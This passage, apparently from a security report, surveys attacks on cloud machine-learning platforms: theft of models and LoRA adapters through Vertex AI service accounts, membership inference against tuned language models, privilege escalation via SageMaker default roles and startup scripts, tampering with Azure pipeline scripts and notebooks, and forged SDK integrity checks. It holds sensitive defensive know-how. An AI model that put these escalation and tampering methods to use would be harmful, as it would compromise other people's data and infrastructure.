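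An earlier paper, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), tried to infer how many examples a customer had used. It studied text-to-image models, so it offers little evidence about language models.

An attacker who also has the base model can attempt membership inference, testing whether a particular text was in the training data. In the insurance company's case, confirming that a letter was in the claims data might reveal that its author had made a claim. The attacker must already have the letter, or a good guess at its wording.

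Researchers usually measure these attacks by the probability that the attack ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. Ran and colleagues attacked LoRA-tuned versions of Llama 2, a language model with public weights, and scored 0.775 on medical questions, 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on conversations with an assistant. Their attacker knew nothing about the training data but had both the base model and the adapter, much like someone who steals an adapter for a public model. Comparing the tuned model with its base consistently made the attack stronger.

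*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports attack scores between 0.86 and 1.00 against ordinary LoRA tuning. The strongest attack used a second model tuned in the same way on another part of the same dataset, which a thief would rarely have. A simpler attack, which compared the tuned model with a reference model, scored 0.51 on a set of conversation summaries, 0.82 on German Wikipedia articles, and between 0.89 and 0.97 on data resembling the base model's original training text. An adapter's privacy therefore depends heavily on its training data and on what the attacker already has.

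Customers can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the result. A fairly weak privacy setting lowered the average score of Marek and colleagues' strongest attack against LoRA from 0.93 to 0.64 on data unlike the base model's original training text, and from 1.00 to 0.71 on similar data. They note, however, that closed models such as Gemini don't offer this kind of tuning through their APIs. They also could not test closed models for leakage, because those models don't output the detailed probabilities that the attack needs.

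Recovering unknown text is harder than recognising known text, but it is sometimes possible. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning increased how often attackers could extract personal information, and attacks that reconstructed names and other details removed from the data beforehand. The attacker must be able to run the model for these attacks, so an adapter for a closed base model would not be enough.

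A thief may not need the customer's documents to produce a rival model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the difference between a base model and its tuned version to select similar documents from a public collection. The method needs the weights of both models. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80%, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and a benchmark of 88%. A competitor of the insurance company might use the method to find public text that teaches a similar skill, but it would not reproduce the claims letters.

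*MineGrad* (2026) describes a more direct way to recover training data, but its attacker tampers with the base model and the adapter modules used for fine-tuning. Someone who copies a finished adapter from a bucket has had no chance to do that.

A stolen adapter can expose the customer's data as well as the tuning if the base model is public. Published research has shown only much cruder inferences from the adapter file alone when the base model is closed.

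### The same account in 2026

In June 2026, Hadad reported that he had again read other deployments' models using an account named `custom-online-prediction`. He started as an outsider and replaced a model file while the victim was uploading it. Once his code was running in the serving container, the account's token gave him access to buckets belonging to other deployments in the same tenant project. One contained a complete model, including its trained weights, built with the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Unlike an adapter, such a model needs no separate base model.

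| Access with the endpoint account | November 2024 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Other deployments' model files | All deployed models | Models from other deployments, including a complete TensorFlow model |
| Adapters of tuned language models | Copied | Not mentioned |
| Other deployments' container images | Downloaded | Addresses of Google's internal images seen in logs |
| Kubernetes clusters | Entered with read-only rights | Names seen in logs |
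| Tenant project's logs | Not mentioned | Read |
| BigQuery in the customer project | Not mentioned | Names of datasets and tables, and lists of who has access |

The BigQuery access is surprising because reading model files is the only permission that Google Cloud guarantees for this account. Hadad's test showed that the account had other permissions, though a customer could easily take the guarantee to mean that it had none. The token also had the broadest OAuth scope on Google Cloud.

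The 2026 result means that Google's 2024 fixes either never restricted the account to its own deployment's files or later stopped doing so. Google may have blocked the steps that ModeLeak used to copy images and adapters, since Hadad doesn't mention copying either. But he was studying model uploads and may not have tried.

About four weeks before ModeLeak appeared, Venables (2024) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a Google team had found and fixed previously unknown vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, and that Google had changed the platform's architecture to harden it. The team also found similar flaws in the tuning architecture of another large cloud provider. Venables does not say whether any of the vulnerabilities overlapped with Unit 42's findings. Unit 42's tests may date from late 2023, so they could have preceded Google's changes. Despite these changes, one deployment could still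 read another's model in early 2026.

There is no official account of the 2024 fix that would settle the question. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform had no entry for ModeLeak, and neither did its separate list for generative AI as of January. Google published a bulletin in December 2024 about another Vertex AI flaw that required no action from customers, so the omission can't be explained only by customers having nothing to do.

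After Hadad's report, Google made two fixes that changed how the SDK names staging buckets and checks who owns them. They prevent an outsider from replacing a model by his method, but do not limit what the endpoint account can read. Hadad describes no change to the account, so a poisoned model that a customer deploys by mistake may still be able to copy the models beside it. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks using the upload flaw.

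A custom service account guards against this kind of theft only if the customer attaches it to the untrusted model. Giving the valuable model a custom account would not help if a poisoned model still ran under the default account and could read every bucket. The custom account also needs narrow permissions, because the poisoned code can use any permission the customer grants to the account. Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, so a company with many endpoints can't give each its own.

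Unit 42 recommends checking every model before deployment and keeping test environments separate from production. On Vertex AI, using a separate customer project gives stronger separation because it should have its own tenancy unit. If the insurance company tested downloaded models in such a project, a poisoned one could still read the other models deployed there, but neither Unit 42 report shows a way for it to reach the production models.

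## Default roles in Amazon SageMaker

Customers can edit a SageMaker execution role, unlike a Vertex AI service agent. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains how to find the role a notebook environment uses, change its permissions or switch to a different role.

The customer owns the execution role but may not have written it. SageMaker's quick setup creates the role along with a domain, which is an environment for notebooks, users and storage. According to AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*, the domain, its user profile and its shared spaces all get this same role. A customer can start work without looking at the role's permissions, which for some time covered far more than SageMaker's own files.

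### A downloaded model that altered another service's scripts

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* examined the roles that several AWS services create for their customers. The role that SageMaker's quick setup created could list, read and write every S3 bucket in the account. At the insurance company, a notebook for testing a claims model could have opened the payroll files and overwritten another team's model weights.

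Write access was the more dangerous permission because many AWS services keep working files in the customer's S3 storage. AWS Glue, which prepares and moves data, keeps its job scripts there. Someone who changes a script changes what Glue does the next time it runs the job, and Glue runs the job under a different role.

Aqua's researchers tested this with a malicious model from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models. They packaged the model with a Python file, giving it a name that SageMaker's serving software looks for. The software calls one function in the file when it loads the model and another when it makes a prediction. When a user imported the model into SageMaker, the code ran under the execution role, used predictable bucket names to find the buckets that hold Glue's scripts, and added a backdoor to the scripts. The backdoor was meant to steal the Glue role's credentials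 when a job next ran. Aqua reported that its code had altered every such bucket in the account, but did not report collecting any Glue credentials.

The user in the test had set `trust_remote_code` to false, but this did not stop the attack. The option controls whether Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs the Python code that comes with some models. SageMaker's serving software is a separate program that runs its own file regardless of this setting, so the model's code could still run.

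An attacker could also gain administrator access by changing templates for CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds cloud resources from a written description. Aqua described a Glue job that monitors for new templates and inserts an administrator role into one before another user deploys it. This works only if that user has permission to create roles, as people who deploy templates often do. The SageMaker role could write to the same buckets, so code in a notebook could have tried this without Glue.

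As with Unit 42's poisoned model on Vertex AI, the attacker only needs an employee to download and deploy a malicious model. But Aqua's model changed files in the customer's own account rather than a tenant project, so the customer can log and stop such changes.

Aqua also found the problem in Ray, the library involved in XM Cyber's read-only attack. When Ray sets up machines on AWS, it creates a role with a hardcoded policy that grants full access to S3. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua by the time Aqua published its findings.

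### Passwords, sign-in systems and container images

The S3 rights were in addition to `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`, a managed policy. AWS writes and maintains the set of permissions in a managed policy, which customers can attach to a role but not edit. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* describes an attempt to reach other parts of the account from a notebook with the quick-setup role.

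They first tested the role on three entries in AWS's store for passwords and keys. The role could list all three, but AWS refused to let it read a key for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud resources. It could read a database password that carried a SageMaker label, and a key from another SageMaker domain because the key's name began with the prefix that the policy allows. The policy therefore separates SageMaker's secrets from other secrets, but it does not stop one SageMaker team from reading another's.

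The role could also manage users in Cognito, an AWS service that handles sign-in for a company's applications. SageMaker needs some of these rights to register the workers who label training data, but the policy extends them to every Cognito user directory in the account. The researchers created a user, added it to a group called "IT-Admins" and signed in to an internal application that could manage the account's users and storage. They had set up the account with such a group, so the result depends on how a company uses Cognito. They also found a database user name and password in one of the container images they downloaded.

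AWS role credentials have no OAuth scopes, so code in the notebook could use these permissions without a limit like the one on XM Cyber's token. The notebook was also connected to the internet by default, so an intruder could send out whatever the role could read.

### When AWS checks who may use a role

When someone assigns a role to a new SageMaker notebook or training job, AWS checks that they have the `PassRole` permission for that role. Without this check, an engineer who lacks access to payroll files could read them by starting a notebook with a role that has access.

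The standard policy weakens this check considerably. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) pointed out that `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` lets its holder pass any role in the account that SageMaker can use. Code in one domain's notebook could therefore create a second notebook under another domain's role and open it. Giving each team its own role provides little protection if each role includes permission to use the others. The policy doesn't let the notebook take roles that SageMaker can't use, such as those reserved for other services and, normally, an administrator's personal role.

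Withholding `PassRole` does not protect notebooks that already have a role. According to Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, from around 2019, a user with `PassRole` could start a new notebook under a stronger role, while a user without it could still open an existing notebook and use its role if they had permission to create a sign-in link for it. Rhino Security Labs regarded these as mistakes in how customers assign permissions and said they were technically not vulnerabilities in AWS.

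In *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, Daniel Grzelak of the security firm Plerion later described how a user who cannot open a notebook can still run code with its role. SageMaker lets administrators attach a script that runs whenever a notebook starts, usually to install software. A user can stop the notebook, attach a different script and start it again, and the new script then runs with the notebook's role. The user needs permission for each step, and the role must have rights that the user lacks.

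AWS checks `PassRole` only when somebody sets the role, so the check doesn't stop anyone from adding a new script later and keeping the same role. Google's `actAs` check has a similar gap on Ray clusters.

Grzelak published a working demonstration but did not list the permissions of the account he used. AWS's documentation supports his conclusion, however. *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* warns that anyone who can change startup scripts and manage notebooks can run code with the execution role's credentials. It advises customers to give those permissions only to trusted administrators and to require approval for changes to startup scripts in production. The warning is undated, so it is unclear whether AWS wrote it before or after hearing from Grzelak.

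He doubted that the behaviour is a vulnerability and called it an unfortunate side effect of the platform's design. AWS could close the gap by checking `PassRole` again whenever a script changes, though this would presumably lock out administrators who maintain notebooks but cannot assign roles. Until AWS does so, companies have to treat permission to edit a startup script as permission to use everything the notebook's role can access.

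Monitoring for passed roles would probably miss the change, because Grzelak's method creates no new notebook and passes no role. The security company Elastic's detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, for instance, flags people who create SageMaker resources under roles they don't normally use. Grzelak recommends checking the account's activity log for someone who stops, updates and restarts a notebook they don't usually manage.

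### The 2021 notebook takeover

All of these routes require either some access to the customer's account or a user who loads a malicious model. In December 2021, the cloud-security company Lightspin (2021) announced a flaw that let an attacker with an ordinary AWS account take over another customer's notebook. Gafnit Amiga, who found the flaw, gave the details in a post that Security Boulevard republished as *AWS SageMaker Jupyter Notebook Instance Takeover* (2021).

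SageMaker gave each notebook a web address under the same parent domain. A site can set a cookie, a small value stored in the browser, that the browser also sends to other addresses under that parent. JupyterLab, the notebook software, used one such cookie to tell a user's genuine requests from requests forged by another website. Amiga could edit the page her own notebook displayed, so she made it set the cookie to a value she chose. The victim's notebook then accepted a forged request containing the same value as genuine.

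The attacker had to know the name of the victim's notebook. The victim had to be logged in to AWS, open a link to the attacker's notebook and click once more on the page. The victim's browser then made the victim's notebook install an extension that Amiga had written. When the victim next opened their notebook, the extension collected the execution role's credentials from the metadata server.

Unlike the SageMaker findings above, this flaw crossed the boundary between customers, and AWS treated it as an ordinary bug. AWS added a check that a request to a notebook comes from that notebook's own page. It made the fix on its own side, so customers did not have to do anything. The fix closed one way into the notebook, but what an intruder could do there still depended on the role.

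### What root access adds

SageMaker gives notebook users root access by default. In 2025, the security company Tenable reported that 90.5% of organisations that had configured SageMaker had root access enabled on at least one notebook (AWSInsider, *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures*). The figure is based on systems that Tenable's products scanned between December 2022 and November 2024, so it describes companies that use those products. A company with one such notebook among a hundred counts the same as one that has never changed the setting.

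With root access, a user can read and edit every file on the notebook's machine, install software, and remove or alter system components. An intruder could replace a library that the notebook's next user relies on, or switch off monitoring software. AWS enables root access because data scientists often need to install new packages.

Root access on a notebook gives no additional rights in the cloud account. Account rights come from the execution role, and the notebook's ordinary code needs that role's credentials to fetch training data. An engineer without root can therefore still use the role, so disabling root would not have protected the payroll files from the broad S3 policy. Root on one notebook also doesn't give control of anyone else's machine.

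Tenable's percentage therefore measures how often companies leave a default in place, and is weak evidence of how many could lose their data. Tenable (2025) also found that 77% of organisations had given their Vertex AI notebooks Google's default Compute Engine service account, which it describes as overprivileged. This figure is more relevant to data loss because a notebook's service account determines what it can reach beyond its own machine.

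SageMaker notebooks give users root access by default, but one of AWS's own compliance checks, *sagemaker-notebook-instance-root-access-check*, marks notebooks with root enabled as non-compliant. Security Risk Advisors' *Privilege Escalation in AWS and GCP Machine Learning Instances* (2024) reported that users could regain root on SageMaker and Vertex AI notebooks after an administrator had disabled it, because of errors in how AWS and Google had configured the machines. Both companies have since fixed this. AWS's documentation states that SageMaker startup scripts still run as root even when root access is disabled.

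### New roles became narrower, but old ones did not

After Aqua's disclosure, AWS limited the S3 access of SageMaker's default role to buckets created during setup. It also narrowed the default roles for Glue and for EMR, its service for processing large datasets, and emailed affected customers that they needed to restrict their existing roles. Amazon told The Hacker News that SageMaker and the other services were "operating as expected" and that it had resolved the issue by modifying the policies for default roles (*AWS Default IAM Roles*, 2025).

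The problem is fully resolved only for customers who arrived after the change. According to SentinelOne, the narrower policy covers only newly created roles, and older roles keep their broad access until someone edits them. This is because the setup had written the S3 permissions into a policy in each customer's account, and AWS changed only the version it gives to new customers.

AWS had a practical reason not to edit the old roles itself. Some customers had surely come to rely on the broad access, perhaps without knowing it, because their jobs read data from buckets that the setup had not created. Removing the access would have stopped those jobs. Similarly, services may add permissions to AWS managed policies but do not remove any, so that updates don't break what customers already have. SageMaker customers can repair an overly powerful role themselves, but they are also responsible for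 doing so. Aqua did not report how many customers acted on the email.

An old role can also provide a way around the limits on a new one. If the insurance company created a second domain after the change, notebooks in that domain would start with the narrower S3 access. But the standard policy still allows them to pass any role that SageMaker can use, including the old broad one. Code in the new domain could use the method Palo Alto Networks described to start a notebook under the old role and read every bucket.

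The table compares quick-setup roles created before and after the change. Its entries are inferred from the published policies and the reports above, and no published test of the new role covers every row.

| Right | Older role | Newer role |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write every S3 bucket | Yes | No |
| Read and write buckets with "sagemaker" in the name | Yes | Yes |
| Read and write buckets with "aws-glue" in the name | Yes | Yes |
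| Pass any role that SageMaker can use | Yes | Yes |
| Read passwords labelled for SageMaker | Yes | Yes |

The third row is relevant to Aqua's own test. AWS removed the general permission to write to S3, but `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` separately allows changes to files in any bucket with "aws-glue" in its name, which includes Glue's default script buckets. Judging by the policy's text, a malicious model could still alter Glue scripts from a new default role. It could no longer directly alter CloudFormation templates, which had been the shorter route to administrator permissions. A company can block the remaining route by giving its models a role without the standard policy.

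AWS's documentation leaves some doubt about the first row. The quick-setup guides for its China and European clouds still list `AmazonS3FullAccess`, a managed policy that gives complete access to S3, among the policies attached to the new role. The guides may be out of date, or the change may not have reached those regions. A customer can check by reading the role's policies.

Palo Alto Networks advises against the quick setup for a company's production work and recommends the longer setup for organisations, which offers more restricted roles for different kinds of user. In June, AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker Studio now sets up in seconds* (2026) that the quick setup now takes under twenty seconds and attaches a further policy for fine-tuning, evaluating and deploying models, so customers need not create those permissions themselves.

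AWS can add permissions to a managed policy at any time, so a role that uses one can gain permissions after a customer has approved it. To prevent this, customers have to replace the managed policies with their own and update those whenever SageMaker needs a new permission.

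## Stored files that Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker run as code

Aqua's malicious model reached beyond SageMaker by editing scripts that AWS Glue would later run under a different role. Wherever a service executes files from storage, anyone who can write to those files can in effect run code as the service, because the service starts the machine, loads the file and supplies the identity.

An administrator can easily miss this, since storage permissions are described only in terms of files. Suppose the insurance company lets a contractor upload scanned claims letters to a storage account that also holds its training scripts. The contractor can't start a job, but can replace a script and wait for the next run, which executes the new code with all the rights of the job's identity.

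A provider can prevent this by running a copy of the file that the writer cannot change, or by checking the file before running it. Microsoft adopted the first method for Azure pipelines after Orca Security reported an attack on them. AWS built a check into SageMaker's SDK, but an attacker could forge the proof it relied on.

### A changed script in an Azure pipeline

An Azure pipeline is a series of jobs, such as cleaning text and then training a model on it, that can run on a schedule. In 2025, Orca Security described a test that used one of Microsoft's ready-made pipelines for classifying text. The researchers scheduled it on a compute instance, the machine that runs a user's notebooks and can also run jobs. They then created a second user whose only access was to read and write the workspace's storage account.

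That user could open the invoker scripts that start each pipeline step. Azure kept each step's files in a directory with the same name in every workspace the researchers checked, so an attacker would know where to put a file. The researchers replaced the script for a text-preparation step and edited its settings file to make Azure run their code.

At the next scheduled run, the compute instance executed the new script, which read a secret from the workspace's vault and printed it. Azure saved the output as a log in the same storage account, so the attacker could read it with storage access alone and needed no outside connection. Orca notes that Microsoft doesn't expect customers to put their own secrets in this vault, so the theft works only where someone has done so.

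The researchers next gave the compute instance a managed identity with administrator rights over a vault outside the workspace. They could not easily get that identity's credentials from the pipeline's environment, but they found a workaround and read a secret from that vault.

The last test gave the storage-only user control of the whole subscription. The altered script requested a token without naming a managed identity, and single sign-on let it obtain one for the researcher who had created the compute instance. That researcher held the Owner role on the subscription, which includes the right to assign roles, so the script used the token to make the storage-only user an Owner as well.

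Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* warned of "full subscription compromise under default configurations". Single sign-on was on by default, but full compromise also required that a subscription Owner had created the machine. If a data scientist with rights only in the workspace had created it, the token would have given the attacker only those rights. A small company where one person administers the subscription and also trains the models is therefore more exposed than a large one that separates the two jobs.

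Orca also suggests that an attacker could gain the Contributor role over the surrounding resource group through a system-assigned identity, which Azure creates along with a machine or workspace. But the documentation Orca quotes describes the workspace's identity, and Microsoft says that users cannot obtain that identity's token. A compute instance has its own identity, and customers grant it permissions separately. This part of Orca's account is therefore less certain than the subscription takeover, which used the owner's token.

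### Microsoft's answer and what the snapshot protects

Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. It also clarified its documentation to warn that the storage account contains code that runs on the workspace's machines, and that people who can edit this code can gain access to the workspace's data and credentials. It tells customers not to give storage access to anyone who shouldn't have access to the workspace's machines or identities.

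A customer who knows about this rule can follow it. The insurance company could give its contractor a separate storage account for scanned letters and let only the people who train models use the workspace's account.

But the two kinds of access are not equivalent. According to Microsoft's *Create an Azure Machine Learning compute instance*, users in a workspace cannot share a compute instance as a development environment, yet Orca's user got code to run on someone else's instance and acted as that person across the subscription. Orca also points out that the second vault lay outside the workspace, so a boundary around the workspace and its storage would not have contained the attack.

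Microsoft nevertheless changed Azure pipelines to schedule jobs from a snapshot of each component's code (a component is a reusable pipeline step) instead of reading the script from storage at run time. Orca reports that editing the stored script no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs, which blocks its original attack.

The edited script can still run later, because Azure picks up changes when someone re-registers or updates the component. An attacker can alter a script and wait for a colleague to do either. The new snapshot will then contain the attacker's version. The snapshot ensures that later jobs run the code Azure copied, but the team must still check that the copied code is what it wrote.

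The protection also depends on where Azure keeps the snapshots. In *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, a 2023 conference talk on research at the security company Trend Micro, Surana listed snapshots, notebooks, models and scripts among the contents of a workspace's storage account. If the new snapshots are there too, a user with write access to the account might be able to edit them directly unless Azure locks or checks them. Orca does not say where Azure stores them or how it protects them.

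Orca still advises customers to restrict write access to the account. It also recommends using storage settings that prevent changes to important scripts or keep earlier versions, and checking a script's checksum before running it. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so comparing it with a saved checksum reveals changes, unless the attacker can edit the saved one too.

The snapshot does not limit the tokens that a malicious script can obtain once it runs. Microsoft promised Orca that it would turn single sign-on off by default in a future version of the API, but it is unclear whether it has. According to a February 2026 copy of Microsoft's guide to compute instances, Azure turns single sign-on off when an administrator creates an instance for a colleague and includes a setup script or custom application. Only the colleague can then turn it on, presumably because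 the administrator's script could otherwise collect the colleague's token.

Customers can disable single sign-on on an existing instance without waiting for a new default. Microsoft's command-line reference, *az ml compute*, lists a command for this, though a March 2026 copy still labels the command a preview. Disabling single sign-on keeps the user's token from the script but leaves the managed identity available, so that identity also needs narrow permissions.

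### Notebooks and the storage key

Azure stores notebooks in a file share in the workspace's storage account. NetSPI found that anyone who could read and write that file share could add a cell (a block of code) to another person's notebook, even without permissions in Azure Machine Learning. Microsoft acknowledges that users who share a workspace can modify each other's code, but NetSPI considered the risk from people with only storage access less well documented.

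The notebook format lets an author hide a cell's code and output. NetSPI used these settings in its test, and after the added cell had run, the page showed little more than a green check mark. The added code runs when the notebook's owner runs every cell, or automatically if the notebook is scheduled. Even if outgoing traffic is blocked, the attacker may still get the results, because the code can write them into the notebook file.

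Microsoft's snapshot applies to pipeline components, so it may not protect a notebook that someone runs manually. NetSPI recommends monitoring the file share for unusual changes to notebook files, which customers can do through Azure's diagnostic settings.

Even a user with the Reader role, which does not allow changes, could attempt this. Security researchers Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov had shown that a Reader could retrieve the saved credentials for a workspace's datastores, which are its connections to storage and databases. Microsoft had fixed that flaw by the time NetSPI examined it, but NetSPI found the same weakness at another address in the service, which returned the access key for the storage account that holds the notebooks.

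A Reader could use this key to edit a notebook, wait for a colleague to run it and collect the colleague's token. This turned a read-only role into control of code on a machine, just as a Viewer could do in the Vertex AI attack XM Cyber described. Microsoft promptly fixed the second fault after NetSPI reported it. NetSPI does not date the fix, but a sample notebook in its post is timestamped 28 August 2024, so the research was probably under way by then.

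People with write permission on the workspace can still retrieve the storage keys and saved database logins. NetSPI published a tool that collects them, including logins for SQL, PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. An attacker who alters one notebook could steal a user's token, use it to retrieve these logins and then access databases outside the workspace.

Microsoft says that Azure can create a compute instance only if the storage account allows access by key. Customers who want to use these machines therefore cannot disable the account's keys, and have to protect a credential that works for anyone who holds it.

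### Leaked keys and a certificate that outlasted them

Trend Micro's researchers had earlier found other ways to steal the storage key. A compute instance connects to the workspace's file share so that its user can open notebooks, and Azure used the key to make this connection. Surana found the key in clear text in four places on the machine, including logs and the configuration files of Microsoft's management agents. (These agents are background programs that maintain the machine and have no connection with AI agents.)

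Surana also found users' access tokens in the web server's logs. Someone who posted an error log on a public site to ask for help could expose a token, and a malicious library on the machine could read one. Microsoft fixed the exposure of keys, which is listed as CVE-2023-23382 in the public catalog of known software flaws.

Another flaw, CVE-2023-28312, let other machines on the same private network read a compute instance's logs. One of Microsoft's software agents answered their requests without requiring a login, and the notebook software's logs could include commands the user had run as root. Microsoft fixed this flaw as well.

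The same talk examined machines that run separate training jobs. Surana broke out of a job's container and reached the underlying machine, which belonged to a Microsoft subscription. The machine was not shared with other customers, but when Surana left a file on it, deleted the job and started another in the same workspace, the new job sometimes ran on the same machine with the file still there.

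Surana and Fiser's *You Can't See Me* describes how an intruder could keep access after leaving the machine. Each compute instance had a certificate and a private key, which Microsoft's agents used to identify the machine to Azure. The researchers copied the pair and tried it from elsewhere. The service that normally supplies identity tokens refused their request, but a second service, used by the file-sharing agent, accepted it.

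The second service returned an encrypted copy of the storage key, which they could decrypt with other values from the compute instance. They could also obtain tokens for the managed identity, although only code on the machine it belongs to is supposed to be able to request them.

Customers normally replace a storage key they suspect has been stolen, but an intruder with the certificate could fetch the new key and continue to read or edit the files. The certificate was valid for two years from the machine's creation, and the researchers found no way to cancel it except by deleting the machine. Azure's sign-in logs looked almost the same whether the certificate was used legitimately or by an intruder, and they didn't include the IP address a request came from.

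Trend Micro reported the flaw on 7 April 2023. In July, Microsoft rated it low severity and said it would release a fix within 30 to 45 days. The researchers had planned to present the work at a conference that summer but withheld the details at Microsoft's request because the method still worked. Microsoft later confirmed that it had fixed the flaw as of January 2024 and that the certificate no longer works outside the compute instance.

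The low rating is understandable because an intruder first had to get into the machine, but it gives little weight to the two years of access that could follow or to how hard that access was to detect. The mistake also occurred outside machine learning. *Breaking Managed Identity Barriers in Azure Services* reports that in April 2022 Fiser and Surana obtained tokens from Azure Functions, a service for running small programs, and that these tokens worked outside Azure. A fix was still in progress in September 2023.

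Microsoft accidentally exposed one of its own storage accounts through an overly permissive link. Anyone with the link could read 38 terabytes of data from the company's AI researchers and change the files, which included machine-learning models. Surana and Fiser judged from the account's name and folders that it probably belonged to an Azure Machine Learning workspace. They warned that an attacker could have used the write access to target people who trusted and downloaded the models.

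### A forgeable integrity check in SageMaker's SDK

SageMaker's SDK also stores code for other machines to run. When an engineer marks a Python function to run in the cloud, the SDK packs it into a file in S3, which a SageMaker machine loads and executes. The packing method is related to pickle, so loading an altered file can run an attacker's code. ModelBuilder, the part of the SDK that prepares trained models for deployment, creates files with the same weakness.

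AWS had foreseen that someone might alter these files. The SDK protected them with an HMAC, or hash-based message authentication code. It used a secret key *k* and the contents of the file *m* to calculate a short tag

*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

The machine that loads the file recalculates the tag with the same key *k* and rejects the file if the two tags differ. Someone who replaces *m* with a malicious file *m*′ but does not know *k* cannot produce the matching tag.

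The machine needed the key for this check, so the SDK put it in an environment variable. SageMaker's "describe" calls, which show the settings of a job or model, returned this variable in clear text. A user who could view the settings and write to the file's location in S3 could read *k*, calculate HMAC(*k*, *m*′) and replace the original file with *m*′. The machine would then accept the malicious file as genuine.

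Neither permission looks especially dangerous by itself. A company might let an auditor view every job's settings and let many employees write to a shared bucket. Code in a notebook with SageMaker's older default role could already write to every bucket in the account.

AWS disclosed the first of these flaws, CVE-2026-1777, in February 2026. Its two public descriptions differ. NVD's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that the exposed key belonged to ModelBuilder and that a planted file would run the next time the training job ran. The advisory text in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1888* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, instead describes functions that engineers send to the cloud.

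The OSV text also describes an attack in the opposite direction. A remote function's result returns through S3 to the program that started it. An attacker who forged the result could run code in that program, which might be on the engineer's laptop. Narrowing the job's execution role would not protect the laptop, because the code would run with the engineer's local rights.

In May, AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) reported that ModelBuilder exposed its key through three other calls, and that the SDK's code for Triton, a program for serving models, did not check the files at all. In September, AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported an exposed key in SageMaker pipelines. Neither bulletin mentions any real attack.

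| Flaw | Disclosed in 2026 | How an attacker got past the check | Fixed in SDK version 2 | Fixed in SDK version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1777 | February | Read the key with `DescribeTrainingJob` | 2.256.0 | 3.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-8596 | May | Read the key with `DescribeModel`, `DescribeEndpointConfig` or `DescribeModelPackage` | 2.257.2 | 3.8.0 |
| CVE-2026-8597 | May | No check to pass | 2.257.2 | 3.8.0 |
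| CVE-2026-83551 | September | Read the key with `DescribePipeline` | 2.256.0 | 3.11.0 |

A customer who installed the February fix and then stopped updating was still exposed to both flaws disclosed in May. On version 3, a customer who installed the May fix was still exposed to the pipeline flaw. AWS had already removed the pipeline key from version 2 in release 2.256.0, which also fixed the February flaw, but left it in version 3 until 3.11.0.

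According to Safety's *PyPI* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in Python packages, code planted through the ModelBuilder flaw runs in the serving container with the permissions of the SageMaker execution role. At the insurance company, someone allowed only to view endpoints and edit model files might gain access to customer records the role can read.

The Triton flaw required only write access to the model's files, similar to the access Orca needed to run code in Azure. Yet AWS classed the flaw as a vulnerability, while Microsoft called Orca's finding intended behaviour. One difference is that SageMaker's SDK was supposed to check model files and its Triton code failed to do so, whereas Microsoft had told Orca's researchers that storage access already implied access to the machine.

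Updating the SDK does not fix everything that customers created with it. AWS warns that models built with an affected version may keep the exposed key in their settings until the customer rebuilds them, so a company could install every update and still have an old endpoint whose key any authorised viewer can read. AWS also tells customers to update their existing pipeline definitions. Remote functions need only the new SDK because each call creates a new job.

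Customers who cannot update immediately can recreate a ModelBuilder model without the exposed variable. For pipelines, AWS recommends restricting who can view the definitions and giving each user a separate S3 location. The workaround in the OSV text for the February flaw concerns certificates for downloading models. It would not stop anyone from reading the key, so it may be meant for a different problem.

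### Signing with a private key

The machine that checks a file's HMAC needs the same secret key that created it, so anyone who obtains the key from the machine's settings can create valid HMACs. Hiding the key from the "describe" calls would block one way of getting it, but other code on the machine could still read it.

For pipelines in version 3 of the SDK, AWS replaced the HMAC with ECDSA, a signature method that uses two related keys. The private key, *d*, stays on the engineer's computer and creates the signature:

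*s* = Sign(*d*, *m*)

The machine uses the public key, *Q*, to check that *s* matches the file. The two keys are related by

*Q* = *dG*

where *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Calculating *Q* from *d* is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover *d* from *Q* on the curves in common use. A user who reads *Q* in a pipeline's definition can check signatures but cannot create one for a malicious file.

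The public key needs protection from changes even though it can be visible to everyone. An attacker who could edit both the pipeline definition and the stored file could substitute their own public key and sign the file with the matching private key. Changing the pipeline requires a much stronger permission than viewing it. An attacker who got into the engineer's computer could also sign the file with the original private key.

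The private key never leaves the engineer's computer, so the training machine cannot use it to sign the results it sends back. Those results must be verified another way. AWS's September bulletin describes how the new signatures protect functions sent to SageMaker, but not how the engineer's program checks the results.

If a file is complete before the job starts, a plain hash could serve the same purpose without a secret. The SDK would put the file's checksum in the job's definition, and the machine would compare it with the checksum of the file it loaded. An attacker could read the checksum but, if the hash function is secure, could not feasibly make a different file that matched it. As with the public key, this works only if the attacker cannot change the definition.

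These checks detect changes made after the engineer prepares the file. If the engineer unknowingly downloads and packages a malicious model, the SDK will sign it, and SageMaker will accept the valid signature.

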